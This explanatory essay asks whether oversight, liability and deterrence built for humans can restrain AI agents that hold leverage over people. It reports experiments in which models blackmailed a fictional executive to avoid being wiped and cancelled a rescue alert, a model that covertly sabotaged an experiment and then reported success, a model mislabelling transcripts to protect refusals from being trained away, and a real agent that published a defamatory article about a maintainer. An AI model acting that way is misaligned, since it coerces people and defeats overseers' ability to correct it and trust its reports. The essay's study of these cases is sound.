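# Can oversight and accountability built for humans constrain AI agents that hold leverage over people?

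## Leverage, and what human accountability assumes about the actor

Suppose a company lets an AI system run its office email, and the system finds a compromising message and uses it to pressure an employee into a decision. Would the supervision, lawsuits and criminal penalties that restrain a human blackmailer also restrain the system? The case is plausible, because *Agentic misalignment*, by the AI developer Anthropic, reports that AI models in simulated companies resorted to blackmail although nobody had told them to. Anthropic uses the title phrase for cases where an AI system deliberately chooses a harmful act that nobody asked for, in pursuit of its goal.

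### AI agents and leverage

An AI agent is an AI model that is given a goal and tools, such as email, a web browser or the means to run code, and chooses its own steps. It can send an email that a chatbot could only draft. The developer is the company that trains and supplies the model. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent running and gives it access. These are often different parties, which matters when someone has to pay for damage.

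*Agents of Chaos*, a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of running agents, gives a fair idea of what an AI agent consists of. Each agent ran continuously and had a human owner, its own virtual machine, persistent storage, and accounts on email and the chat service Discord, where both the owner and strangers could reach it. These are ordinary tools, but a person who had them and a grudge could put a good deal of pressure on somebody.

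Leverage is the power to make a person worse off, or to withhold something they need, used to change what they do. Persuasion works differently: it offers reasons, and the listener can shrug them off at no cost. Deception works by planting a false belief, and it collapses when the victim learns the truth. Leverage can survive full knowledge. The victim may understand the situation perfectly and give in anyway, because refusing has become expensive. (The two can mix, of course. A threat may be a bluff.)

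*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture first delivered in 1959, models blackmail as a small game. The victim can comply or resist, and the threatener can then accept the outcome or punish. The victim's choice depends on whether they believe that punishment will follow resistance. They have reason to doubt it, because punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off. A blackmailer who publishes the secret, for example, can no longer demand money for keeping it. Ellsberg applied the same analysis to deterrence, and called both coercion. The criminal law against blackmail therefore has the same structure as the offence, since it is also a threat that has to be believed.

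Secrets are the most familiar kind of leverage, and blackmail in the narrow sense is a demand backed by a threat to reveal damaging information. An agent that can publish doesn't need a secret to threaten someone's reputation, because it can threaten to run a hostile article about them, accurate or not. An agent can also control something a person needs, such as a password, a payment or a half-finished piece of work due on Monday. The mildest form is social pressure, where the agent copies in the person's colleagues, or keeps asking in front of them, until it becomes embarrassing to keep refusing. This form is also the hardest to define, because any pushy co-worker does the same in small doses. How much leverage an agent has depends mostly on what its operator has connected it to, so one that sees only a calendar has very little.

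### Why blackmail is a crime

Lawyers have long puzzled over blackmail, and the puzzle matters here because the proposed solutions require different things of the blackmailer. The legal scholar James Lindgren gave the best-known statement of the puzzle in 1984. Anyone may ask another person for money or a favour, and anyone who knows a secret may ordinarily tell it or keep it. "But if I combine these rights it is blackmail", he wrote, as quoted in Gordon's *Truth and Consequences* (1993).

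Berman (2011), in *Blackmail*, explains why the crime of blackmail looks odd. A threat is usually as permissible as the act threatened. A shopkeeper may refuse to hand over goods, so he may threaten to refuse unless the customer pays, which Berman calls bargaining. Breaking someone's legs is not permitted, so threatening to do it isn't either, and Berman calls that kind of threat extortion. Blackmail is an exception to this rule. In Berman's standard example, an acquaintance who learns that a husband is cheating may lawfully tell the wife, but commits a crime if he asks the husband for $10,000 to keep quiet.

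Lindgren answered that three people are involved, and that the wife is the one with a claim to the information. The blackmailer makes money by bargaining with her interest in knowing, which isn't his to use, while she gets neither the information nor the payment.

Gordon doubts that there was ever a paradox in the strict sense. A paradox would require a general rule that whoever may do a thing may also threaten to do it unless paid, and she points out that no such rule exists. Citizens, for example, may vote as they please but may not sell their votes. She also thinks Lindgren has to invent a new right for third parties when ordinary morality is enough, since the blackmailer wrongs the person he threatens. Westen (2012), in *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, argues that some truly paradoxical cases remain. He thinks lawmakers keep punishing them because of an intuition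 that inflicting harm is culpable when harm is the actor's motivating purpose, even if he reasonably thinks it the lesser evil. Some libertarians would legalise blackmail, and Dominiak and Wysocki (2025) criticise that position on libertarian grounds in *Libertarianism and the Paradox of Blackmail*.

The choice among these explanations matters for AI agents. Economists mostly object to blackmail as wasteful, because people spend effort finding damaging information only to suppress it again. Gordon's central case is someone who acquired the information solely to extract an advantage. An office agent rarely fits either description, because it reads the mail as part of its job and finds the secret by accident. Berman calls this accidental kind of blackmail "adventitious" and criticizes the economic theory for failing to explain why the law should punish it. Westen's account depends on purpose,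 which is hard to establish for software.

Lindgren's account of blackmail carries over to AI agents most easily, because the leverage belongs to a third party whether a human or an AI uses it. An agent that offers to hide an employee's misconduct from the employer if the employee leaves it switched on is bargaining with information the employer had an interest in knowing. Berman mentions a man whose embarrassing secret is that he wets the bed, which no one else seems to have a claim to know. He uses the case against a different theory, but it seems to be a problem for Lindgren's too. The wrong in that case looks more like coercion of the victim, which is the explanation Berman himself prefers.

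### What the human mechanisms take for granted

Few societies rely on the good character of people who know secrets to prevent blackmail. DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a law firm's commentary on the Anthropic experiments, lists the measures used against human misconduct: training, monitoring and discipline inside companies; police, courts and whistleblower programmes outside them; and penalties such as fines, prison, lost licences and orders to pay compensation. Most of these measures are versions of one of four mechanisms.

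| Mechanism | Meaning | What it assumes about the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | People can see what an actor does and can correct or stop it | Works at a speed people can follow; shows intentions they can read |
| Accountability | The actor must answer for its conduct to someone who can impose consequences | Remains the same actor from the deed to the reckoning; can give its reasons; has something to lose |
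| Liability | The actor is legally responsible for compensating harm, or for bearing punishment | Has an identity a court can establish, a state of mind it can judge, and assets or a body within its reach |
| Deterrence | The expected consequences make the act worse for the actor than refraining | Cares about its own future, and will still be there when the consequences arrive |

Statutes and staff handbooks seldom state these assumptions because they are so ordinary for humans. One is that the actor keeps the same identity over time. A blackmailer who writes a letter in March and stands trial in November is the same man, and his criminal record follows him afterwards. Professional licences and references also work only because they attach to one person who cannot easily become another.

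A human actor also has something to lose. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, bases most of his argument on this point. His example is a scientist tempted to loosen a check so that a failed simulation appears to succeed. She knows before she decides that the shortcut may have consequences for her personally. DeBardeleben concedes that this pressure is often weak and not always fair. It is valuable because it is already present when she makes the choice, whereas an investigation comes later.

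Intention matters because most serious crimes require mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness. Judges and jurors infer that state of mind from the defendant's words, motive and conduct, drawing on a lifetime of experience with how people behave. The inference is easy with a human blackmailer, because the demand makes the purpose clear. Supervisors rely on the same kind of experience when they notice that a colleague has started acting strangely.

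The assumption people are least likely to notice is that the actor works at human speed. Weekly meetings and annual audits suit actors who sleep, hesitate and type by hand. DeBardeleben recounts the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by an agent that had escaped an OpenAI test. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days, and no human had directed each step. The intrusion involved no leverage over anyone, but a supervisor reading an agent's outgoing mail would also have too many actions to review in time.

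Finally, a court can enforce a judgment only if the defendant has something it can act on, such as money to pay damages or a body to imprison. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when he cannot pay what a court could award, and such a defendant has little reason to fear a lawsuit. Criminal law fills part of that gap because a court can imprison even a defendant who has no money.

### When a threat of punishment works

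Deterrence is the only one of the four mechanisms with a standard formula. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published 1968) proposed treating crime as economists treat any other choice. On this view, a person commits an offence if its expected utility is greater than what he could get by using his time and resources elsewhere. Criminals may have the same motives as other people but face different costs and benefits.

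Write *Y* for the gain from the offence, *p* for the probability of conviction and *f* for the punishment, converted into money. Becker makes the conversion for prison by adding lost earnings to the value the prisoner places on lost freedom and consumption. With *U* for the utility of a sum of money, the expected utility of the offence is

*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*).

If the offender is indifferent to risk, so that each dollar counts the same to him, this reduces to *Y* − *p* × *f*. If we also ignore what else he might do with his time, the offence is deterred when the probability of the sanction times its cost, *p* × *f*, exceeds the gain, *Y*.

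Berman's blackmailer wants $10,000 from the husband, who we assume will pay. The other figures are invented for illustration. A conviction brings a year in prison, which costs the blackmailer $60,000, counting $45,000 in wages and $15,000 for the loss of his freedom. If he thinks the chance of conviction is one in four, the expected sanction is $15,000, so he would lose $5,000 on average and refrains. But victims of blackmail have an obvious reason not to go to the police, so perhaps the chance is only one in ten. The expected sanction is then $6,000, and he would gain $4,000 on average. He would break even at a chance of one in six.

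A man with no job would lose no wages under the same sentence, so the year would cost him $15,000, and at one chance in four the expected sanction would be $3,750. That is too little to deter him, even though the law and the risk of being caught are the same as for the first man. Becker makes the general point that a prison term of a given length costs more to people who could earn more outside. If *f* were zero, even certain conviction would deter nothing, and the worry is that this is true of sanctions on software.

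In the simplified version, doubling the probability of conviction has the same effect as doubling the punishment. Judges have tended to regard certainty of detection as the stronger influence. Becker cites two studies of seven felonies across American states that mostly support the judges. Offences were less common where conviction was more likely or punishment was heavier, and the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. He concludes that offenders, on balance, like risk. The studies report correlations between states, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if one state changed its policy. Still, they suggest that a mechanism that rarely catches anyone cannot easily compensate with heavier sentences.

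The formula also assumes that *f* falls on whoever makes the choice, which is easy to miss because it is always true of people. A human blackmailer deciding whether to send the letter weighs the gain against the risk of going to prison himself. An AI agent can choose the act while a company bears the penalty.

### Three views

The main positions on how to constrain agents differ over what to do about that gap.

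One view is that accountability already falls on the right parties, because people and companies decide what an agent can do, and existing law can hold them liable for what it does. They can be liable through their own fault or through vicarious liability, which makes one party, typically an employer, pay for wrongs that another commits while acting for it. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* similarly says that allocating accountability should create efficient incentives to reduce harm, but it also notes that when several parties could have prevented an accident, each can blame the others.

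Another view is that duties and sanctions should fall on the agent itself, which would first need a lasting identity and something to lose.

DeBardeleben defends the third position, that nobody can currently punish an agent in a way that affects what it chooses, so it has to be restrained beforehand by limits on what it can reach and independent review of what it proposes to do.

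## Blackmail by AI agents in controlled experiments

Each of these views assumes that an agent might choose to coerce people without being asked. Much of the evidence that agents do so comes from a single fictional office scenario that Anthropic created in 2025 and other researchers have since reused.

An early version appears in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests of that model. The testers set the model to work as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. They also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did this in 84% of runs even when the emails described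 the new system as more capable and sharing its values, and more often when they implied that the values differed. (A run is one pass through the scenario from the beginning. The same model can behave differently each time, so the results are rates.)

### Inside the invented company

Anthropic published the fuller study, *Agentic misalignment*, in June 2025. It covered 16 models from seven developers. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, seven of the 16 were versions of Claude, and the rest came from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

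The researchers gave each model a mission to promote American industrial competitiveness, access to the company's email, and the ability to send messages. The model then read that the company was dropping its American focus for a global one, and that an executive named Kyle Johnson was going to wipe the model at 5 p.m. that day and install an updated version. The emails also revealed that Johnson was hiding an affair. Nobody asked the model to threaten him, but other emails discouraged milder responses by showing that the decision-makers were unavailable and, in some versions, that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Johnson's mind.

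In one run Claude wrote to Johnson that the board and others would receive documentation of the affair if he went ahead with the wipe. According to VentureBeat, it added, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential". This is blackmail in the narrow sense, and it fits Lindgren's account well, because the agent was bargaining with information in which Johnson's wife had the real interest. Ellsberg found that most threats are weak because carrying them out would also harm the threatener. This threat lacks that weakness, because an agent facing deletion at 5pm has little to lose by sending the emails before then.

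A run counted as blackmail only if it passed two checks. Another model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had to judge that the message was attempted blackmail, and an automatic text search had to find the right email addresses and threatening words. The text search could miss a veiled threat. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) used a similar scenario, but its AI grader counted implicit threats as blackmail. That grader ignored the model's private reasoning and had separate categories for other kinds of coercion and for reporting a concern through legitimate channels. Blackmail rates from different graders are therefore not directly comparable.

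All 16 models blackmailed Johnson in at least some runs. VentureBeat and *Good Models, Bad Choices* between them give the rates for six:

| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

These are 2025 models, and their developers have all released successors.

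### What sets the threat off

The researchers also ran a control version in which the models still found the secret in the mail, but nothing threatened them or their goals. Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, quotes the result that no model blackmailed anyone and that the only misconduct was in one sample out of a hundred, in which Meta's Llama 4 Maverick leaked confidential information.

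The researchers tested the threat of replacement separately from the conflict over goals. In one variation, the model would be replaced by a better-performing system with exactly the same objectives, and models still resorted to blackmail. In one run, Claude Opus 4 reasoned that it could not verify Johnson's assurance about the new system's priorities, and that "self-preservation is critical". Salib also reports high rates of misconduct in versions where the model had no assigned goal.

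A second set of runs kept the goal conflict but removed the threat of replacement. The company changed direction, and an apparent competitor that shared the model's original mission asked it for confidential plans. The researchers made clear that nobody would replace the model for refusing and that leaking would not improve its standing. All 16 models leaked documents at least occasionally. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in 4% of runs and GPT-4o in 6%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and the Gemini models did so in 99% or 100%. VentureBeat concludes that either a goal conflict or a threat of replacement was enough on its own to produce harmful behaviour. But leaking documents does not coerce anyone, so the runs with a threat of replacement are better evidence about coercion.

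Some harmful runs contained no threat. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.6 posed as an automated security system and emailed Johnson's wife about the affair, falsely claiming that company policy required the notification. The model made no demand, like the acquaintance in Berman's example who tells the wife, so the email was not blackmail. It still did the damage that a blackmailer threatens. An employer's rule against threats alone would not have prohibited the email.

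In the study's most extreme scenario, which involved no leverage, Johnson was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would have brought help. Salib reports that models cancelled it in about 60% of runs on average, with DeepSeek-R1 at 94% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at zero. The scenario was meant to test whether models treat some acts as too serious to consider. Salib thinks that, of the study's scenarios, models were most likely to recognise this one as staged.

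### Telling the model not to

The researchers then added explicit prohibitions to the instructions. One told the model not to jeopardise human safety, and another told it not to spread personal affairs or "use them as leverage". Blackmail fell from 96% of runs to 37%. A rule that more than a third of employees broke under pressure would be a poor control, but it did prevent most of the threats. Benjamin Wright, one of the study's authors, told VentureBeat that the remaining cases were a failure of training. He also stressed that the team had left out other safeguards, such as a person or another AI model checking the agent's messages. (Other researchers have since tested workplace safeguards on the same scenario.)

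The prohibitions carried no penalty, and it is hard to see what penalty the operator could have added. The agent already expected to be deleted at five o'clock. If deletion is a penalty for the agent at all, it is the most severe one available. Obeying the prohibitions would not have prevented it, so the additional sanction for blackmail in Becker's formula was zero.

Another variation asked the model to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Claude blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. This gap is consistent with models behaving better when they think someone is watching, as people do. But the researchers didn't assign the beliefs, so the gap could have another cause. A run in which the model happens to reason cautiously may be more likely both to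 mention a test and to avoid blackmail. Both figures are also far below 96%, so asking the question seems to have made blackmail less likely whichever answer the model gave.

### Did the models know it was wrong?

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. The instructions in the blackmail scenario describe this reasoning as private. The version in *Thought Branches* (2025), adapted from Anthropic's, offers the agent a "secret scratchpad" that no one else will see.

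Several models used this space to plan the threat. GPT-4.5 wrote that with only minutes left, the best move was to "leverage Kyle's sensitive personal situation". Grok 3 Beta called the plan "risky and unethical" but went ahead, writing that it might be the most effective way to get a delay. In the espionage scenario, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it was violating corporate confidentiality but that national security outweighed this.

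Salib, a law professor, thinks that if a human had written such a record, any factfinder "would call it intent, not error". He claims only that purpose best explains what the models did, not that they have real intentions or experiences. He also argues, without relying on the written reasoning, that the misconduct was not accidental, because accidents would not occur so much more often when the model was under threat. Misconduct was common under threat and almost absent otherwise.

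That second argument is stronger, because a chain of thought may not reflect what produced the act. Anthropic reports in its system card that Claude Opus 4's reasoning was generally consistent with its behaviour but often left out important information that influenced it. *Thought Branches* asserts in its subtitle that interpreting a model's reasoning requires resampling, or generating it repeatedly, and a single transcript is weak evidence of motive. However, the pattern across conditions shows only that the behaviour served an end. The best evidence that a model recognised the act as wrong comes almost entirely from what it wrote, so if that writing is unreliable, the evidence is too.

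In the system card's tests, Claude Opus 4 nearly always described its extreme actions openly and did not try to hide them, so a person reading its output would have seen the blackmail at once. Sonnet 3.6's use of a false identity shows that supervisors could not count on such openness from every model.

### The objection that the scenario allowed only one way out

Critics of the experiment can cite Anthropic's own system card, which states that the testers designed the scenario to leave Claude Opus 4 two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. The card also states that when the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to key decision-makers. Anthropic stressed that the tests in the larger study also limited the models' choices (Fortune, 2025).

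*Good Models, Bad Choices* treats the results as corner cases and as a sign that existing safety training mostly works, because it took a skilled team to produce the blackmail and nobody had seen it in real use. The test material also gives reason for doubt. An affair, a deletion order and a deadline on the same afternoon look more like fiction than the contents of a real inbox, and the human fiction that models learn from includes many stories in which a cornered character finds a secret and uses it.

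The researchers replied that models from competing developers all behaved alike, which suggests that "this is not a quirk of any particular company's approach". This is good evidence against blaming one company's training methods, but weaker evidence against the complaint about the scenario, because all 16 models read much the same emails and a flaw in those emails would also make them behave alike. The control runs are stronger evidence against that complaint, because they show that the invented office did not produce blackmail by itself.

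Salib accepts that the models had few options but argues that this is not reassuring, because they reliably chose to harm someone and because companies replace their models whenever a better one comes out. He adds that the instructions were gentler than in earlier experiments, one of which told models that nothing but their goal mattered. He expects that many of the models would have tried persuasion first if the emails had not ruled it out. Replacement is surely routine, as he says, but an agent will much more rarely learn of it from the mailbox of a man whose affair it has just discovered, on a day when it can reach nobody else.

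The sceptics' other premise, that such behaviour had not been seen in real use, is harder to defend now. Anthropic's researchers had seen none by June 2025, but a year later *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cited a real agent that published a hostile article about a software maintainer to make him reverse a decision.

The 96% is the chance that Claude Opus 4 blackmails someone if it faces replacement, holds a secret and has run out of milder options. The study does not estimate how often deployed systems meet those conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies run a million email agents and that one in 10,000 meets such a situation in a year. At Claude Opus 4's rate, those 100 situations would lead to 96 blackmail attempts. If only one agent in a million met such a situation, there would be about one attempt a year.

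Operators can more easily limit the situations in which an agent could blackmail someone than change the model, because an agent that can't read executives' email won't find their secrets. Aengus Lynch, who worked on both studies, told VentureBeat in 2025 that permission barriers mostly kept current systems from doing what the demonstrations showed. Those barriers have since become less common. Lynch and colleagues note that by 2026 developers were giving agents more tools and more permission to make decisions without human input.

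The experiment more firmly establishes that AI agents can commit blackmail. Without any suggestion from a user, models from every major developer picked out the useful secret in a set of office emails, connected it to the person with power over them and wrote a threat he could understand. Their training to be helpful and harmless did not prevent this. An employer deciding what to connect an agent to can't assume that the agent will never attempt blackmail.

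### Newer models and their zeros

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the test, meaning that it never blackmails in it. The company attributes the earlier results largely to what the models had learned before safety training, and says that safety training failed to correct it. At the time of Claude 4, the vast majority of that training consisted of chat conversations without tool use, which had been sufficient for chatbots but did not carry over to agents.

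How Anthropic reached a blackmail rate of zero affects how much confidence the result deserves. One approach was to train on honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, using only examples in which the model had resisted. These examples closely resembled the tests, but training on them lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average misconduct rate across three tests, including the blackmail scenario, only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the examples so that the model also deliberated about its values, the rate fell to 3%. They then matched that result with a much smaller set of quite different examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

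The results for the advice examples are encouraging, because a model that improves on a test unlike its training examples has probably learned something more general. But Anthropic warns that training on prompts very similar to the test can lower the blackmail rate without improving behaviour elsewhere. Its example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached a blackmail rate near zero by training on artificial honeypots but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Anthropic also produced these figures for its own products, and it acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

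Lynch and colleagues tested 2026 models from six developers, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and several versions of Claude. They wrote new scenarios, which show what else newer agents do when they disagree with the people in charge. They did not repeat the old scenario, so we can't tell from their work whether GPT-5.5 would blackmail Johnson. An AI auditor played the human characters, each model went through each main scenario 20 times, and another AI model graded the transcripts.

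In one scenario, the agent works at an AI company and objects on ethical grounds to an experiment that its project lead has approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. In the run described most fully, it planted a file of zeros so that the experiment would do nothing, reported success, and admitted the change only when the project lead asked pointed questions. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never did, though many interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs. Twenty runs is a small sample, so a model that never interfered secretly could still have a true rate of up to about 16%, by the paper's 95% interval.

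Another scenario comes closer to pressure on a person. Claude Opus 4.5, as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, found that the company was publishing a misleading safety result. Its managers told it to drop the matter, and software controls blocked its emails to outsiders. Claude then turned to a hesitant junior employee, sent her evidence, kept her informed about who was relying on the result, and helped her word a post in a channel shared with researchers at other AI companies. It also told her repeatedly that she didn't have to act. Claude made no threat, so this was persuasion rather than leverage, but it was persistent and she stood to lose her job. The researchers have no reliable automatic way to count such cases, because each message looks reasonable on its own.

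In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro handled real leverage on behalf of a user, a board member who wanted a colleague's vote. The model found a confidential personnel file on the colleague and drafted a deniable threat. Because the user wanted the coercion, the run is evidence more about obedience than about agents acting on their own.

Most of these experiments use AI graders, a possible weakness that Lynch and colleagues tested directly. They asked models to label transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, so "non-compliant" was always the correct label. When told that this label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time, compared with 3.3% when told that the opposite label would have that effect. Stricter definitions greatly reduced the problem. Other developers' models showed it much less, although the researchers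 had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. Anthropic's 2025 blackmail counts are less exposed to this bias because a run also had to pass the text search to be counted.

### When the model suspects a test

A blackmail rate of zero could mean that a model won't blackmail people, or that it recognises a famous test. There is direct evidence that recognition plays some part. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a technique for finding patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to particular words, including words it never writes. The researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario, which they call "rather contrived and artificial". The patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active while the model was still reading the emails. When the researchers suppressed the patterns associated with being in a test,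 the blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%, according to Lynch and colleagues.

Suspicion explains part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's good score, but probably not most of it, because about 93% of the runs stayed free of blackmail. The 7% blackmail rate is not an estimate of how the model would behave in a real office, because interfering with a model's internal activity may affect its judgement in other ways, and the technique may miss some of the suspicion.

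The bias could also run the other way, if a model that takes the scenario for fiction misbehaves because the story seems to call for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model that often sabotaged its project in secret, and it also wrote most often that it might be in a test, in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. The difference is too small to support a bias in either direction, but it gives no sign that suspicion made this model behave better.

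Testers can't solve the problem by discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test. *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports an experiment with a model that wrote code differently in tests and in ordinary use. After the researchers removed every detectable mention of testing from the model's written reasoning, a difference of 7.0% remained. In a smaller replication with another model, the remaining difference was 65.3%.

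The remaining option is to make tests more realistic. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tried this by simulating a coding agent at work inside an AI company. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* covers Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. It reports that none of them sabotaged research, though the two newer models often refused safety-related tasks. The study did not test for blackmail. The models could not reliably tell ordinary tasks in the simulation from real use, but they could still identify tests of misconduct if asked, because the tasks included a temptation to misbehave.

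## AI agents that put pressure on real people

Incidents outside the laboratory mostly avoid the problem of models recognising a test, but they are harder to interpret because there is no control for comparison and the full record of an agent's instructions may exist only on its operator's computer. Two incidents from 2026 left enough evidence to examine closely. In one, a private individual had released an agent onto the internet. In the other, agents in a British government test began contacting strangers.

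### The rejected code

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Volunteers called maintainers decide which changes to accept. In February 2026, an account named MJ Rathbun on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code, proposed a change to speed up a few lines of the library. The account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software released only weeks earlier that lets people run agents on their own computers.

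Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the proposal. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of his four posts about the case, he explains that AI tools had brought the project a surge of poor contributions. The project therefore required a human who could show that they understood each change. The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners. In his second post, Shambaugh adds that writing up the task took him longer than doing it himself would have.

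The agent went through Scott Shambaugh's record as a programmer and searched the web for personal information about him. On 11 February it published an article of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The article accused him of prejudice and attributed the rejection to insecurity and a wish to protect "his little fiefdom". Its main evidence was that the project had accepted a 25% speed-up from Shambaugh but refused a 36% speed-up from an AI. The agent made up some of the other details. It then posted a link to the article under the closed proposal, with the message "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2026).

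The agent described its conduct more bluntly in a second article, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), which calls the first article a "counterattack" and lists "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons learned. The agent planned to watch whether Shambaugh "doubles down", consider appealing to the other maintainers, and collect further incidents to support rights for AI contributors.

This was pressure on a person's reputation, but it wasn't blackmail in the narrow sense, because the agent had no secret and didn't threaten to reveal one. It also doesn't fit Ellsberg's game neatly, because the punishment came before Shambaugh knew there was anything to resist. By then, the only reasons to give in were to prevent more articles and perhaps to get the agent to withdraw the first one. The article might have more effect on the next maintainer who has to reject an agent's code, since that person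 now knows how an agent can respond to a refusal.

Shambaugh calls the episode an attempt by the agent to bully its way into the software by attacking his reputation. Willison also treats it as coercion. He contrasts it with the unwanted "acts of kindness" that agents from a project called AI Village had sent to well-known programmers the previous December. Those messages wasted people's time, but ignoring them had no consequences.

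### The apology and the damage

The agent soon apologised, both under the closed proposal and in an article titled "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned". In a passage quoted by the blogger DeepakNess, it promised to do better at reading a project's policies before contributing. But it left the original attack online and kept proposing changes to other projects.

The maintainers didn't give in. They later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having, so they would have rejected it from anyone. Shambaugh's reputation was harder to protect, and about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its article rather than to his account or the original discussion.

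Then the technology site Ars Technica covered the story and printed quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. In his third post, Shambaugh treats the handling of this mistake as an example of accountability working. Readers knew who had made the mistake, and both the reporter and the site had a reputation to repair. He had no comparable way to hold the agent accountable, because anyone could edit or copy it and nobody had yet claimed it.

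He also thinks he was an unusually well-prepared target. He knew that the author was an AI agent, so he had no reason to fear that an obsessed human was after him. He had removed his personal details from data brokers, companies that sell such information, and he had hours free that day to write a reply. The attack failed on him, but he believes it would work today against the right person.

### The operator comes forward

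About a week after the attack, the agent's operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously and described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. Shambaugh published much of what the operator told him in his fourth post.

The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not the people the agent could reach online. The operator also switched between several models from different providers so that no single company, including one looking for misuse, could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh had publicly asked which model was behind the attack, but because there were several, it is hard to say which developer's training had failed.

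The operator chose to supervise the agent very little. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". According to the operator, nobody told the agent to attack Shambaugh, and nobody read the article before it appeared. (One sentence in the operator's message reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests a missing "not".) When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator replied only that it should act more professionally.

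The agent ran for six days after publishing the attack, and the operator did not explain why. Shambaugh suspects the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it. The operator also gave only a limited apology, which The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes as "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

Before the operator came forward, the agent argued in a comment about responsibility that a boss can correct, retrain or dismiss a subordinate, and asked what an operator could do to an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. An operator can switch the agent off. Shambaugh asked the operator to do this, and the account had stopped posting by the time he published his fourth post. He puts little weight on the comment, in which the agent seemed confused about whether it had an operator.

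The operator also shared the agent's personality file, a page of plain English that OpenClaw agents read at the start of every session. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes the lines "Don't stand down" and "Push back when necessary". Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it says the agent must not be an "asshole" or leak private information, and that everything else is "fair game". Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was. It contains none of the elaborate tricks people usually need to get a model to misbehave despite its training.

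The one rule against mistreating people evidently wasn't enough. Much more specific prohibitions had only partly worked in Anthropic's experiment, so a vague rule surrounded by encouragement to fight back was unlikely to do better. An agent could also have written that article without thinking it was being an asshole, since it presented the attack as a defence against discrimination.

### How much did the agent decide for itself?

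If the operator ordered the attack, this was a person harassing someone with a new tool. Shambaugh estimates a 20% chance that the operator ordered the attack or foresaw and approved it, a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent.

His evidence against a human impostor is good. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours into that stretch. The agent researched and wrote two long articles faster than a person could have by hand. Their style was typical of AI writing, while the operator's own message rambled and contained spelling mistakes.

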